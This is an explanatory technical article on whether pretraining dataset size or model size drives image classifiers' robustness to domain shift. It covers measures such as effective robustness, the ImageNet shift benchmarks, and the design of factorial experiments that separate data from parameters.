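# Pretraining dataset size and model size as separate causes of robustness to domain shift in image classifiers

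## The question and the background it needs

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "banana" or "payphone". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which process a picture through a long series of simple calculations. These calculations depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called *parameters*, which the training procedure sets using example images. A network usually does well on new pictures that resemble its training images and worse on pictures that don't. *Domain shift* (also called distribution shift) is a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and the images it is tested on, while the classes keep their meaning. For example, a network trained only on photographs may well fail to recognize a banana in a pencil sketch.

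*In-distribution* (ID) accuracy is the share of correct answers on test images from the same distribution as the reference training set. In most of this literature, the reference is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) accuracy is the same share on test images from a different distribution. The gap between the two can be wide. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that a ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet, makes five times as many mistakes across seven OOD test sets as on ImageNet's validation images.

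Pretraining an image classifier on a much larger dataset usually raises its OOD accuracy, and so does making the network larger. But developers have nearly always made both changes at once. OpenAI's CLIP, introduced by Radford and colleagues, learned from 400 million captioned images, and the image network in its best version has about 0.3 billion parameters. Four years later, *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented a Meta model with 1.9 billion parameters and 5.4 billion captioned images, roughly six times the parameters and thirteen times the images. The Meta model averages 86.6% over six ImageNet-type tests, five of them shifted, which is the highest average in the paper's comparison. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a mid-sized Perception Encoder, with a small classifier fitted on 16 labelled images per class, averages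 82.8% on four shifted test sets, against 61.6% for the best earlier method built on CLIP. These scores don't show whether the improvement comes from the additional images or the additional parameters.

Even better-matched pairs of published models do little to separate the effects of data and model size. EVA-18B, with 17.5 billion parameters and 2 billion captioned images, averages 84.1% on the same six tests. A Perception Encoder with 0.3 billion parameters averages 83.9% at the same image resolution. These similar scores don't show that data matters and parameters hardly do, because Bolya and colleagues finished training their small model by making it imitate the 1.9-billion-parameter one, and they had also reworked the training recipe. With the data held at 2.3 billion captioned images and the training computation roughly fixed, their reported gains in average robustness from successive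 recipe changes add up to 5.7 points. The recipe alone can therefore change the score by more than many of the differences between published models.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to separate the effects of different kinds of scale, which they said nobody had yet done in a principled way. They concluded that larger training sets and larger models both help substantially. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the source of its training images and hardly at all from their number. Part of the conflict comes from how the two papers measured robustness. Djolonga and colleagues counted errors on shifted images, while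 Fang and colleagues looked at *effective robustness*, the OOD accuracy beyond what a model's ID accuracy would predict. The answer matters for budgeting because training on more images is a one-time cost, while a larger network usually costs more every time someone uses it.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and zero-shot classification

*Pretraining* is a first round of training on a large, general collection of images. In supervised pretraining, the network learns to predict each image's class label. Image-text pretraining uses captions instead of labels. CLIP does this with two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs and adjusts both encoders to move each image's embedding closer to its own caption's embedding and further from those of the other captions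 in the batch.

*Fine-tuning* trains the pretrained model further on the labelled images of the target task. The usual method replaces the network's last layer with a new one that has an output for each target class, then trains all the parameters. A lighter variant, the *linear probe*, keeps the encoder fixed and trains only the new last layer.

*Zero-shot classification* assigns images to classes without training on the target task. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a banana," the text encoder embeds the sentences, and the model picks the class whose sentence embedding is closest to the image's embedding. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. Radford and colleagues gained almost 5 points on ImageNet by using full sentences instead of bare class names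 and averaging over 80 phrasings.

### The model families and their names

ResNet is a family of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture so that each early calculation combines only neighbouring pixels. The names give the number of layers and their width relative to the standard, so a ResNet-101x3 has 101 layers, each three times as wide as standard. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) lists 23 million parameters for the ResNet-50x1, 401 million for the ResNet-101x3 and 965 million for the ResNet-152x4. In the names of OpenAI's CLIP models, the suffix refers to computation rather than width, so RN50x4 is a ResNet-50 enlarged until it needs about four times the computation.

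The Vision Transformer (ViT), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Every patch can draw on every other from the first layer on. This design has less built-in knowledge about images than a convolutional network, so a ViT has more to learn from data. In a name like "ViT-B/16", the letter gives the size of the network, which can be Base (12 layers, 86 million parameters), Large (24 layers, 307 million) or Huge (32 layers, 632 million). The number is the side of a patch in pixels, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches at size 16 and 49 at size 32.

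An architecture name such as ViT-B/16 does not specify the training data. CLIP refers to a training method and the models it produces, not an architecture. Radford and colleagues trained five ResNets and three ViTs with it, all on the same 400 million image-text pairs. A CLIP ViT-B/16 and a ViT-B/16 pretrained on class labels therefore have nearly the same image network, but differ in their images, labels and training objective.

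### Dataset size, samples seen, model size and compute per image

*Pretraining dataset size* is the number of distinct images, or image-text pairs, in the pretraining set. *Samples seen* is the number of images shown during training, counting repeats, which equals the batch size times the number of steps. Suppose one network is trained on 1 million images, each shown 90 times, and an identical network is trained on 90 million images, each shown once. Both have seen 90 million samples and used the same amount of computation, but the second network's dataset is 90 times larger.

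Real training schedules often change both the number of distinct images and the number of samples seen, counting repeats. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their Base models for 300 passes (*epochs*) over ImageNet but only 7 over JFT-300M, a Google collection of 303 million images. JFT-300M holds about 233 times as many images as ImageNet, but training on it used only about 5.4 times as many samples. Repetition is also normal at web scale. CLIP's 32 passes over 400 million pairs come to 12.8 billion samples, and the largest Perception Encoder was trained on 86 billion samples from 5.4 billion pairs, or about 16 repetitions of each pair. Bolya and colleagues point out that in CLIP-style training the penalty for a pair depends on the other pairs in its batch, so the network can still learn something from a repeated pair when the rest of the batch is different.

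*Model size* is the number of learned parameters. *Compute per image* is the number of arithmetic operations the network performs on one picture, and it can change greatly while the parameter count stays the same. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have practically the same number of parameters, but ViT-B/16 uses smaller patches and so has four times as many to process. Dosovitskiy and colleagues report that 7 epochs on JFT-300M took 55 exaFLOPs for ViT-B/32, 224 for ViT-B/16 and 196 for ViT-L/32 (an exaFLOP here is 10<sup>18</sup> operations). Going from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/32 therefore more than triples the parameters but lowers the computation by an eighth. Higher image resolution also increases computation without meaningfully increasing model size.

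Image-text models contain both an image encoder and a text encoder, so "model size" is ambiguous unless the encoder is specified. Bolya and colleagues list their smallest model at 0.1 billion parameters, which counts only the image encoder; its text encoder has 0.31 billion. A larger text encoder does not necessarily improve performance. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), a Base image encoder averaged 38.4% on a set of zero-shot tasks over three training runs when paired with a Tiny text encoder, and 37.6% when paired with a Giant one.

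### The pretraining sets

Seven collections recur in the experiments on this subject.

| Pretraining set | Size | Kind of label |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1.28 million images | 1,000 classes, labelled by people |
| ImageNet-21k | 13 to 14 million images | about 21,000 classes |
| JFT-300M | 303 million images | about 18,000 classes, noisy labels |
| OpenAI's set for CLIP | 400 million pairs | text found with the image |
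| LAION-400M | about 400 million pairs | text found with the image |
| LAION-2B | about 2 billion pairs | text found with the image |
| DataComp-1B | about 1.4 billion pairs | text found with the image |

"ImageNet" without a suffix nearly always means ImageNet-1k. ImageNet-21k contains ImageNet-1k, so a model pretrained on the first and fine-tuned on the second is trained on many of the same photographs twice. Dosovitskiy and colleagues put the size of ImageNet-21k at 14 million images, Djolonga and colleagues at 13 million, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues at 12.8 million. JFT-300M is internal to Google, and an image in it can have several labels. Bhojanapalli and colleagues count about 375 million labels in all.

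OpenAI gathered its pairs by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 queries, mostly common words from the English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. It released the CLIP models but not the images. The two LAION sets are open collections of the same general type from the non-profit organisation LAION. DataComp-1B is the filtered set from a project that compared ways to select web data.

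Models in different rows of this table differ in more than the number of pretraining images. JFT-300M also differs from ImageNet-21k in its image source and classes, and the web sets use free text instead of class labels.

### The test sets

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, distinguish *natural* shifts, where the test images are unmodified, from *synthetic* shifts, where existing images are altered by computer. Of the test sets below, only ImageNet-C is synthetic.

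| Test set | The shift it represents |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, gathered by repeating ImageNet's own collection procedure |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions of 200 ImageNet classes: paintings, embroidery, toys |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches of all 1,000 classes |
| ImageNet-A | Unmodified photographs of 200 classes that a ResNet-50 got wrong |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet validation images with noise, blur, weather or digital damage |
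| ObjectNet | Objects photographed at odd angles, in unusual poses and places |
| iWildCam-WILDS | Wild animals, photographed by automatic cameras at new locations |

Of the ImageNet shifts, ImageNet-V2 looks the most like ImageNet, but models still lose accuracy on it. Fang and colleagues put the typical drop at 12 percentage points for ImageNet models and 6 for CLIP, although people do about equally well on the old and new photographs. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of image corruption at 5 strengths each. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) gives the sizes of three other sets: 7,500 images in ImageNet-A, 50,000 in ImageNet-Sketch, and 50,000 in ObjectNet, which shares only 113 of its 313 classes with ImageNet. Unlike the other sets, iWildCam-WILDS has its own animal classes and training images. Its in-distribution test uses images from the cameras that supplied the training set, and its out-of-distribution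 test uses images from other cameras.

Results on two of these sets, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, need careful interpretation. ImageNet-A contains only images that one ResNet-50 misclassified, so comparing ResNets with ViTs on it may be unfair to the ResNets, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues warn. ObjectNet's scenes are so cluttered that the right label is sometimes debatable, and Djolonga and colleagues doubt that its classes mean quite the same thing as ImageNet's.

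The measured benefit of pretraining can also depend on the test set. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) examined 55 pretrained models after fine-tuning on ImageNet, the largest of which had 1 billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs. Some showed substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was only 1.80%. A claim that more data or more parameters "improves robustness" therefore means little without knowing which shift was tested.

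Robustness to adversarial attacks is a separate question from robustness to domain shift. An adversarial perturbation is a very small change to an image, computed to make a classifier fail. In their attacks with full knowledge of the network, Bhojanapalli and colleagues changed no pixel value by more than one grey level. Such attacks matter for security, where an opponent looks for the worst case, but domain shift involves no opponent. Taori and colleagues also found that robustness to synthetic changes, including adversarial ones, often carries over to natural shifts barely or not at all. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs, so results on it count as evidence about domain shift, even though the "A" stands for "adversarial".

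## Choosing a measure of robustness

A classifier pretrained on more images may do better than its predecessor on both ordinary photographs and sketches. Whether it is more robust depends on the measure. Four measures are in common use, and they can rank the same two models differently. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% in-distribution and 75% out-of-distribution, and model B scores 90% and 76%.

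B is one point ahead on *OOD accuracy*. This measure matters most to someone choosing a model for shifted images, since it gives the share of images the model will classify correctly. It doesn't show whether B handles the shift well or is just a better classifier everywhere.

The *ID-OOD gap* is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy. It is 5 points for A and 14 for B, so A now looks far better. The gap is the accuracy a user can expect to lose when the images change. But a useless classifier can also have a small gap. Random guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1% accuracy on both test sets, so its gap is zero.

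The *relative reduction in OOD (out-of-distribution) error* is the percentage by which the error rate on shifted images falls when one model replaces another. If model A has an error rate of 25% and model B has 24%, replacing A with B gives a reduction of 4%. The measure is useful for comparing gains at different levels of accuracy. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% removes half the errors, while raising it from 40% to 45% removes only a twelfth.

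*Effective robustness* is a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that ordinary models with the same ID accuracy would reach. Taori and colleagues proposed it to separate robustness from general improvement. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses the same term for OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, while noting that this differs from the original definition. The ratio behaves quite differently from the original measure, as the example below shows.

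### How to calculate effective robustness

The calculation starts with a set of baseline models. Taori and colleagues used 78 standard models, all trained on ImageNet-1k alone and without special robustness techniques. The models are plotted with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. If the shifted test set covers only some of the ImageNet classes, ID accuracy must be measured on those same classes.

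The second step changes the scale of both axes. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line through raw percentages would eventually predict impossible values. The *logit* transform avoids this by replacing an accuracy *x* with

logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. The logit is 0 at an accuracy of 50% and grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. Its inverse, expit(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), turns a logit back into an accuracy.

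Next, an ordinary linear regression through the transformed points gives a slope *w* and an intercept *b*. The baseline function, which predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, is then

β(*x*) = expit(*w* · logit(*x*) + *b*).

The effective robustness of a model *f* is the difference between its observed and its predicted OOD accuracy:

ρ(*f*) = acc<sub>out</sub>(*f*) − β(acc<sub>in</sub>(*f*)).

Suppose, as an invented example, that the baseline models give a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.6. An ID accuracy of 60% has a logit of 0.41, and subtracting 0.6 gives −0.19, which corresponds to an expected OOD accuracy of about 45%. An ID accuracy of 75% has a logit of 1.10, so the expected OOD accuracy is about 62%. Now suppose that a developer adds training images, and the model's accuracy rises from 60% to 75% in-distribution and from 45% to 62% out-of-distribution.

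| Measure (invented example) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 60% | 75% |
| OOD accuracy | 45% | 62% |
| ID-OOD gap | 15 points | 13 points |
| OOD error | 55% | 38% |
| OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy | 75% | 83% |
| Effective robustness | 0 | 0 |

The model's OOD accuracy has risen 17 points to 62%, and it makes almost a third fewer mistakes on shifted images. The gap between its ID and OOD accuracy has narrowed, and the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy has risen. Its effective robustness hasn't changed, because any baseline model with 75% ID accuracy would also be expected to reach 62% OOD accuracy. If the model had reached 68% instead, its effective robustness would be 6 points.

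The gap and the ratio can therefore improve in a model that only follows the trend. The gap is especially hard to interpret because, on this invented line, it grows from about 8 points at 20% ID accuracy to a maximum of 15 points near 57%, then shrinks. Two researchers who scaled up models in different ranges of accuracy could see the gap change in opposite directions, even though all their models lay on the same line.

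Effective robustness also has a weakness, since it can rise while a model gets less accurate. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained to resist adversarial attacks on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which scores the worst prediction among neighbouring video frames. These networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted test than comparable networks without that training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes, and call an intervention useful only if both measures are positive.

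### The evidence for a linear trend

Effective robustness is only meaningful if ordinary models follow a line. Taori and colleagues checked this on 204 ImageNet models, fitting the line to the standard ones. The fit's R², which equals 1 when every point lies exactly on the line, was 1.00 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet, but only 0.83 on YTBB-Robust, a set of video frames whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

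In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the test to more than 3,000 trained models and to tasks beyond ImageNet. They used the probit transform, which has nearly the same shape as the logit. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images in ten classes, R² was 0.997 on a newly collected version of the test set. For 162 models on FMoW-WILDS, which measures accuracy on satellite images from later years in the region where each model does worst, R² was 0.984. The models included nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests as well as neural networks, so the trend isn't limited to one architecture.

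In these two papers, the most important experiments for separating the effects of data and parameters varied the amount of training data by random sampling. Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets containing between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10. The models trained on fewer images had lower ID and OOD accuracy but stayed on the same line as the others (R² = 0.99). Models with different settings of the hyperparameters that control model size also stayed on the line, as did networks tested after every epoch of training. Miller and colleagues repeated the experiments on several other shifts, including FMoW-WILDS, with the same result.

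Taori and colleagues had found the same on ImageNet. They repeatedly halved the ImageNet-1k training set, down to one thirty-second of its size, or about 40,000 images. They also cut the number of classes from 1,000 to 500, 250 and 125. Neither change affected effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

Both groups tested only subsets of the task's own training set, not of a separate pretraining set, and no ImageNet subset was larger than ImageNet-1k. Taori and colleagues suggest that extra images may improve effective robustness only once ID accuracy is nearly saturated, which their experiment couldn't have detected. A random subset also comes from the same source as the full set, so it has the same mixture of photographs.

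Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why the line appears and why the source of the images might matter. Suppose there are two classes, and each image is a point in a space of *d* dimensions. The images of one class scatter around a centre μ and those of the other around −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. The shift multiplies μ by α, adds a step of length β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. (This β is a number, unrelated to the baseline function above.) A linear classifier with weights θ has an ID accuracy of

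Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On shifted images, the quantity in brackets becomes α/γ times its old value, plus β/(γσ) times the cosine of the angle between θ and Δ. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given θ, so the second term nearly vanishes. This leaves a straight line with slope α/γ on the probit scale.

The argument holds only if the classifier was chosen without any information about Δ. More images from the original source don't provide such information, but pretraining images from elsewhere might, and Miller and colleagues point out that models pretrained on them could then lie above the line. The theory only covers linear classifiers on idealised data, so it can't establish what large networks do, but it gives a reason to expect that the number of images and their source have different effects.

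### How data size can both matter and not matter

Suppose a developer doubles a training set by adding images of the same kind. ID and OOD accuracy both rise, and the model moves up the line relating them. Data size then matters for robustness if robustness means OOD accuracy, but not if it means effective robustness.

The same ambiguity affects claims about model size. The model list published by Taori and colleagues includes five ResNets pretrained on ImageNet-21k, from a ResNet-50x1 to a ResNet-152x4 with about forty times as many parameters. The smallest has an ImageNet accuracy of 80.4% and the largest 85.2%. The five models' effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 is between −1.4 and −0.3 points, with no steady trend by size. The list also has four ResNeXt-101 networks of increasing width, pretrained on a billion Instagram images. Their ImageNet accuracy rises from 82.7% to 85.4%, while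 their effective robustness goes from 1.6 points for the narrowest to 1.3 for the widest. In both families, the larger models are more accurate on the shifted images, but their effective robustness is no higher.

The Instagram networks lie roughly two points above the ImageNet-21k networks. The number of images could be one reason, but the two families also differ in image source, labels and architecture. A ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M has an effective robustness of −0.2, so a very large training set is evidently not enough. The best ImageNet-V2 result that Taori and colleagues highlight among high-accuracy models is also only 2.1 points, from a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes. On ImageNet-R, some models trained on extra data reach as much as 29.1 points, but nobody outside the companies involved knew how many paintings and drawings their training sets contained.

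*CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image changes that vary continuously in strength, reaches a similar result for model size with a different method. Larger versions of the same network lost less accuracy under these changes. The researchers then calculated the partial correlation between model size and OOD accuracy, controlling for ID accuracy, and concluded that the improvement came from higher ID accuracy rather than the number of parameters.

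If a larger network has higher OOD accuracy because its size raises its ID accuracy, the OOD gain is still an effect of size. Taori and colleagues call ID accuracy a confounder, which is apt when the aim is to judge whether a technique helps with shifts beyond what its ID accuracy would predict. But for someone deciding whether to spend money on more images or more parameters, higher ID accuracy is one of the ways that either could raise OOD accuracy, so controlling for it leaves out a benefit they would receive.

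### When the pretraining data differ

The standard baseline models were all trained on ImageNet-1k, so ImageNet's validation images are in-distribution for them but not for a CLIP model that learned from web captions. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned images, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. At a given ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models mostly scored higher on ImageNet-V2 than the ImageNet models did, and so appeared more robust. Shi and colleagues then built a second in-distribution test set from YFCC images, which they labelled by matching captions to ImageNet class names. At a given accuracy on that set, the ImageNet models mostly scored higher on ImageNet-V2, so they appeared more robust than the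 YFCC models.

Both charts used the same models and OOD scores. The conclusion reversed because a model does worse on an ID test set that doesn't match its training data. The baseline then predicts a low OOD accuracy for that model, and the gap between its actual accuracy and the prediction looks like robustness.

Their remedy is to use both ID test sets at once. If *x* and *y* are a model's accuracies on the two sets, the baseline becomes a plane instead of a line:

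β(*x*, *y*) = expit(*w<sub>x</sub>* · logit(*x*) + *w<sub>y</sub>* · logit(*y*) + *b*).

The fit used models trained on each dataset separately and on mixtures of the two in various proportions. In the comparison of ImageNet with LAION, R² rose from 0.22 to 0.98 on ImageNet-R and from 0.28 to 0.94 on ImageNet-Sketch. The average effective robustness of the LAION models over four shifted test sets fell from 5.96 points to zero, and that of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 to 0.77.

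An average near zero is not very surprising, because Shi and colleagues fitted the plane partly to these same models. Models that they downloaded and did not use in the fit are a harder test. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness was 22.6 points measured against the line and 1.3 points measured against the plane, so the plane predicts the accuracy of new models far better. It still underestimates their accuracy on ImageNet-R by 7.5 points.

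Subtracting the plane's prediction can hide some of the benefit of web pretraining. Web collections contain sketches and paintings, and if these help a model recognize such images, its accuracy on a web test set may already reflect part of that help. The subtraction then removes that part of the benefit. An effective robustness of zero on this measure means that accuracy on the two ID sets is enough to predict OOD accuracy. It does not show that web pretraining made no difference on sketches.

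Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) knew of this criticism when they wrote *Interpreting CLIP*, but they kept ImageNet as the only ID test set because they wanted to study shifts away from ImageNet in particular. They calculated both effective robustness and the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy. Zero-shot CLIP models were the most robust on both measures, and supervised ImageNet models typically lost more than half their accuracy on the shifted sets. Using ImageNet as the only ID test set is legitimate when the deployed task starts from ImageNet, but it can't show whether CLIP's training made it robust in general.

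The two-set method also requires knowing what each model was trained on, so no one outside OpenAI can apply it to the original CLIP. Shi and colleagues add that ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R may not be very far out-of-distribution for a model pretrained on billions of web images.

### Shifts without a reliable line

On some shifts, no usable line relates ID accuracy to accuracy on the shifted data. In Camelyon17-WILDS, the task is to spot tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that supplied no training images. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital's samples. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. Predictions from ID accuracy would be nearly useless here, and so would any measure of effective robustness based on them.

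Image noise is another exception. Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images and obtained an R² of only 0.44. Their theory predicts a line only if the shift rescales the natural variation of the images without changing its pattern. Consistent with this, R² rose to 0.93 when they used noise with the same covariance as the images.

On iWildCam-WILDS, a set of animal photographs from automatic cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. The fit was fairly good for the pretrained networks (R² = 0.88) and poor for the others (0.54). The strength of weight decay, a setting that discourages large parameter values, also appeared to shift the trend. On FMoW-WILDS and the new CIFAR-10 test set, pretrained networks stayed on the original line after fine-tuning. Miller and colleagues conjecture that pretraining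 on ImageNet makes a network better at handling varied viewpoints, which helps with new camera positions but not with the satellite images in FMoW-WILDS, all taken from above. Random subsampling may also affect effective robustness on iWildCam-WILDS, since Ramanujan and colleagues later found that the number of *pretraining* images does.

Models with higher ID accuracy sometimes have lower OOD accuracy. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports such cases, and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes one way they can arise. If a model memorises wrongly labelled training examples and the data also contain irrelevant features, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy can become nearly inverse, and scaling can make this worse. Web captions are noisy labels, so this possibility is worth checking before assuming that a larger model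 will follow the usual trend. The good fits on the ImageNet shifts suggest that an inverse correlation isn't typical there.

When accuracy on ImageNet-A is plotted against accuracy on ImageNet, the line bends near the accuracy of a ResNet-50, because ImageNet-A was filtered against that model. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each additional point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A modest increase in data or parameters that carries a model past the bend will therefore look like a very large gain in robustness. Taori and colleagues fitted the two sides of the bend separately, and Shi and colleagues excluded ImageNet-A.

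### What an average can hide

A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups of images. Suppose 90% of the cows in a test set stand on grass and 10% on sand. A model that relies on the grass might recognize 95% of the first group and 30% of the second, for an average of 88.5%. Another that ignores the background might recognize 88% of both groups. The first model has a slightly higher average, although it would miss most of the cows in a set of beach photos.

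*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) examined accuracy across such subpopulations and found a moon-shaped curve instead of a line where spurious features were present. A straight baseline would misjudge even ordinary models on such a curve. Uneven class sizes cause a related problem. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which studies tabular data, not images, plots macro F1 as well as accuracy because accuracy may respond too little to class imbalance. Macro F1 scores each class separately and gives every class equal weight.

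Averaging over test sets has the same drawback. The downloaded LAION models in the study by Shi and colleagues had an average effective robustness of 1.3 points with two ID test sets. The average combines 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, 0.4 on ImageNet-V2 and about −1.3 each on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. From the average alone, a reader would infer a small, general advantage, but the models had a large advantage on ImageNet-R and practically none on the other test sets.

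### Which measures to report together

A study of dataset size and model size should report ID accuracy and OOD accuracy for every model, separately for each test set. Readers can calculate the gap, the ratio and the relative reduction in error from these accuracies, but they can't recover the accuracies from any one of those measures. If the data are labeled by subgroup, the study should also report accuracy on the worst subgroup alongside the average.

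A study should report effective robustness alongside these figures only if the baseline models follow a clear line, and it should list those models and give the R² of the fit. On ImageNet-V2, the standard models of Taori and colleagues include a wide ResNet-101 0.9 points below the line and GoogLeNet 1.0 point above it, so a difference of half a point between two models is weak evidence. If the models come from different pretraining sources, the study should report effective robustness against an ID test set for each source, or say that it can't because the training data are private.

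If OOD accuracy rises but effective robustness doesn't change, the extra images or parameters have made the classifier better in general, and OOD accuracy has risen about as much as ID accuracy predicts. If both rise, OOD accuracy has improved by more than ID accuracy predicts. If effective robustness rises but OOD accuracy falls, a user has no reason to switch models.

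## Designing an experiment that separates data from parameters

To separate the effect of pretraining dataset size from that of model size, an experimenter has to vary each while holding the other fixed. The standard design is a *factorial grid*, with one model trained for each combination of dataset size and model size. Four dataset sizes and four model sizes require sixteen models. Comparing models of the same size across datasets gives the effect of data, and comparing models of different sizes trained on the same dataset gives the effect of parameters. The grid also shows whether extra data helps a large model more than a small one.

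Changing dataset size or model size tends to change other things too, such as the number of training steps and the computation per image. Most of the design work is keeping these from distorting the comparison.

### Draw nested subsets of one source

The datasets should be nested random subsets of a single collection. The experimenter shuffles the full collection once, then takes the first million images, the first four million, and so on, so that each larger set contains all the smaller ones. Comparing two collections, such as ImageNet-21k and JFT-300M, would change the source of the images as well as their number. This mistake produces an apparent effect of dataset size that appears between collections but not between subsets of the same one.

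Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on an early grid of dataset and model sizes in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*. They halved ImageNet-1k six times, down to about 20 images per class. They kept the class proportions constant and limited the subsampling so that no class disappeared. When classes are very uneven, a small random subset can easily lose the rare ones. Models trained on it then fail completely on the missing classes, and the average accuracy makes this look like a general weakness.

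Test images can also turn up in the pretraining collection. In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) removed images from ImageNet-21k that matched any in their test sets. Without this step, a larger subset would contain more of the test images, and accuracy would rise partly because the network had memorised them. An experimenter can check for this by rescoring the models without the overlapping test images. If the benefit of more pretraining data shrinks noticeably, memorisation accounted for part of it.

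### Choose one architecture family and fix the patch size

The networks should share one architecture and differ only in size, because mixing ResNets and ViTs in one grid would confound size with architecture. The four ViTs that Steiner and colleagues used have 5.8, 22, 86 and 307 million parameters, so each is about four times as large as the one before. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead varied the width of a ResNet-50 in seven steps, each with a quarter of the parameters of the last.

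Patch size and image resolution also need to stay fixed, since both affect the computation per image. If the small network uses 32-pixel patches and the large one uses 16-pixel patches, the benefit of finer patches will look like a benefit of having more parameters. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, for example, differ in accuracy even though they have about the same number of parameters.

Even at a fixed patch size, a larger ViT does more computation on each image, so its advantage combines the effects of parameters and computation. Steiner and colleagues trained their 22-million-parameter and 86-million-parameter networks at both patch sizes. Comparing four such models gives a rough idea of how much computation alone contributes, because parameter count and patch size vary separately.

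### Train every combination

An experiment can't separate the effects of data and parameters if it trains only "balanced" models, giving the small network few images and the large network many. Data and parameters then increase together, so very different estimates of their separate effects on accuracy fit the results equally well.

In a full grid of model and dataset sizes, training the largest networks on the largest datasets takes the most computation. Suppose there are four model sizes and four dataset sizes, each four times the last, and every model makes the same number of passes over its data. If computation grows in proportion to parameters times images seen, training the largest model on the largest dataset takes 57% of the total for all sixteen models. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an L-shaped design for language models that needs less computation.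 It varies the amount of data for only the smallest models, and the model size on only the smallest amounts of data. In this example, an L one cell wide would include seven models and use about 2% of the full grid's computation.

But an L this narrow contains no large model trained on much data, so we can only estimate how the two factors combine, using a formula fitted to the low-compute runs. Adding the model with 16 times the parameters and 16 times the images allows a direct measurement, since the L already contains the other three cells of that comparison. The eight models would still use only 6% of the computation for the full grid.

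### Cross the grid with training length

Training runs on two datasets of different sizes can't have both the same number of epochs and the same number of steps. The table shows this for an invented experiment with 1,000 images in each batch.

| Rule | Images in the set | Epochs | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal epochs | 1 million | 30 | 30,000 |
| Equal epochs | 10 million | 30 | 300,000 |
| Equal steps | 1 million | 300 | 300,000 |
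| Equal steps | 10 million | 30 | 300,000 |

If both models train for the same number of epochs, the model with more images also gets ten times as many updates, so some of its advantage may come from longer training. A sign of this is that the small-data model would still improve with more training. If both train for the same number of steps, the small-data model sees every image 300 times and may start to memorise them. Its accuracy then keeps rising on the training images but falls on held-out images. This happened in Djolonga and colleagues' grid, where the longest schedule did worse than a shorter one on every ImageNet-21k subset but not on the full set.

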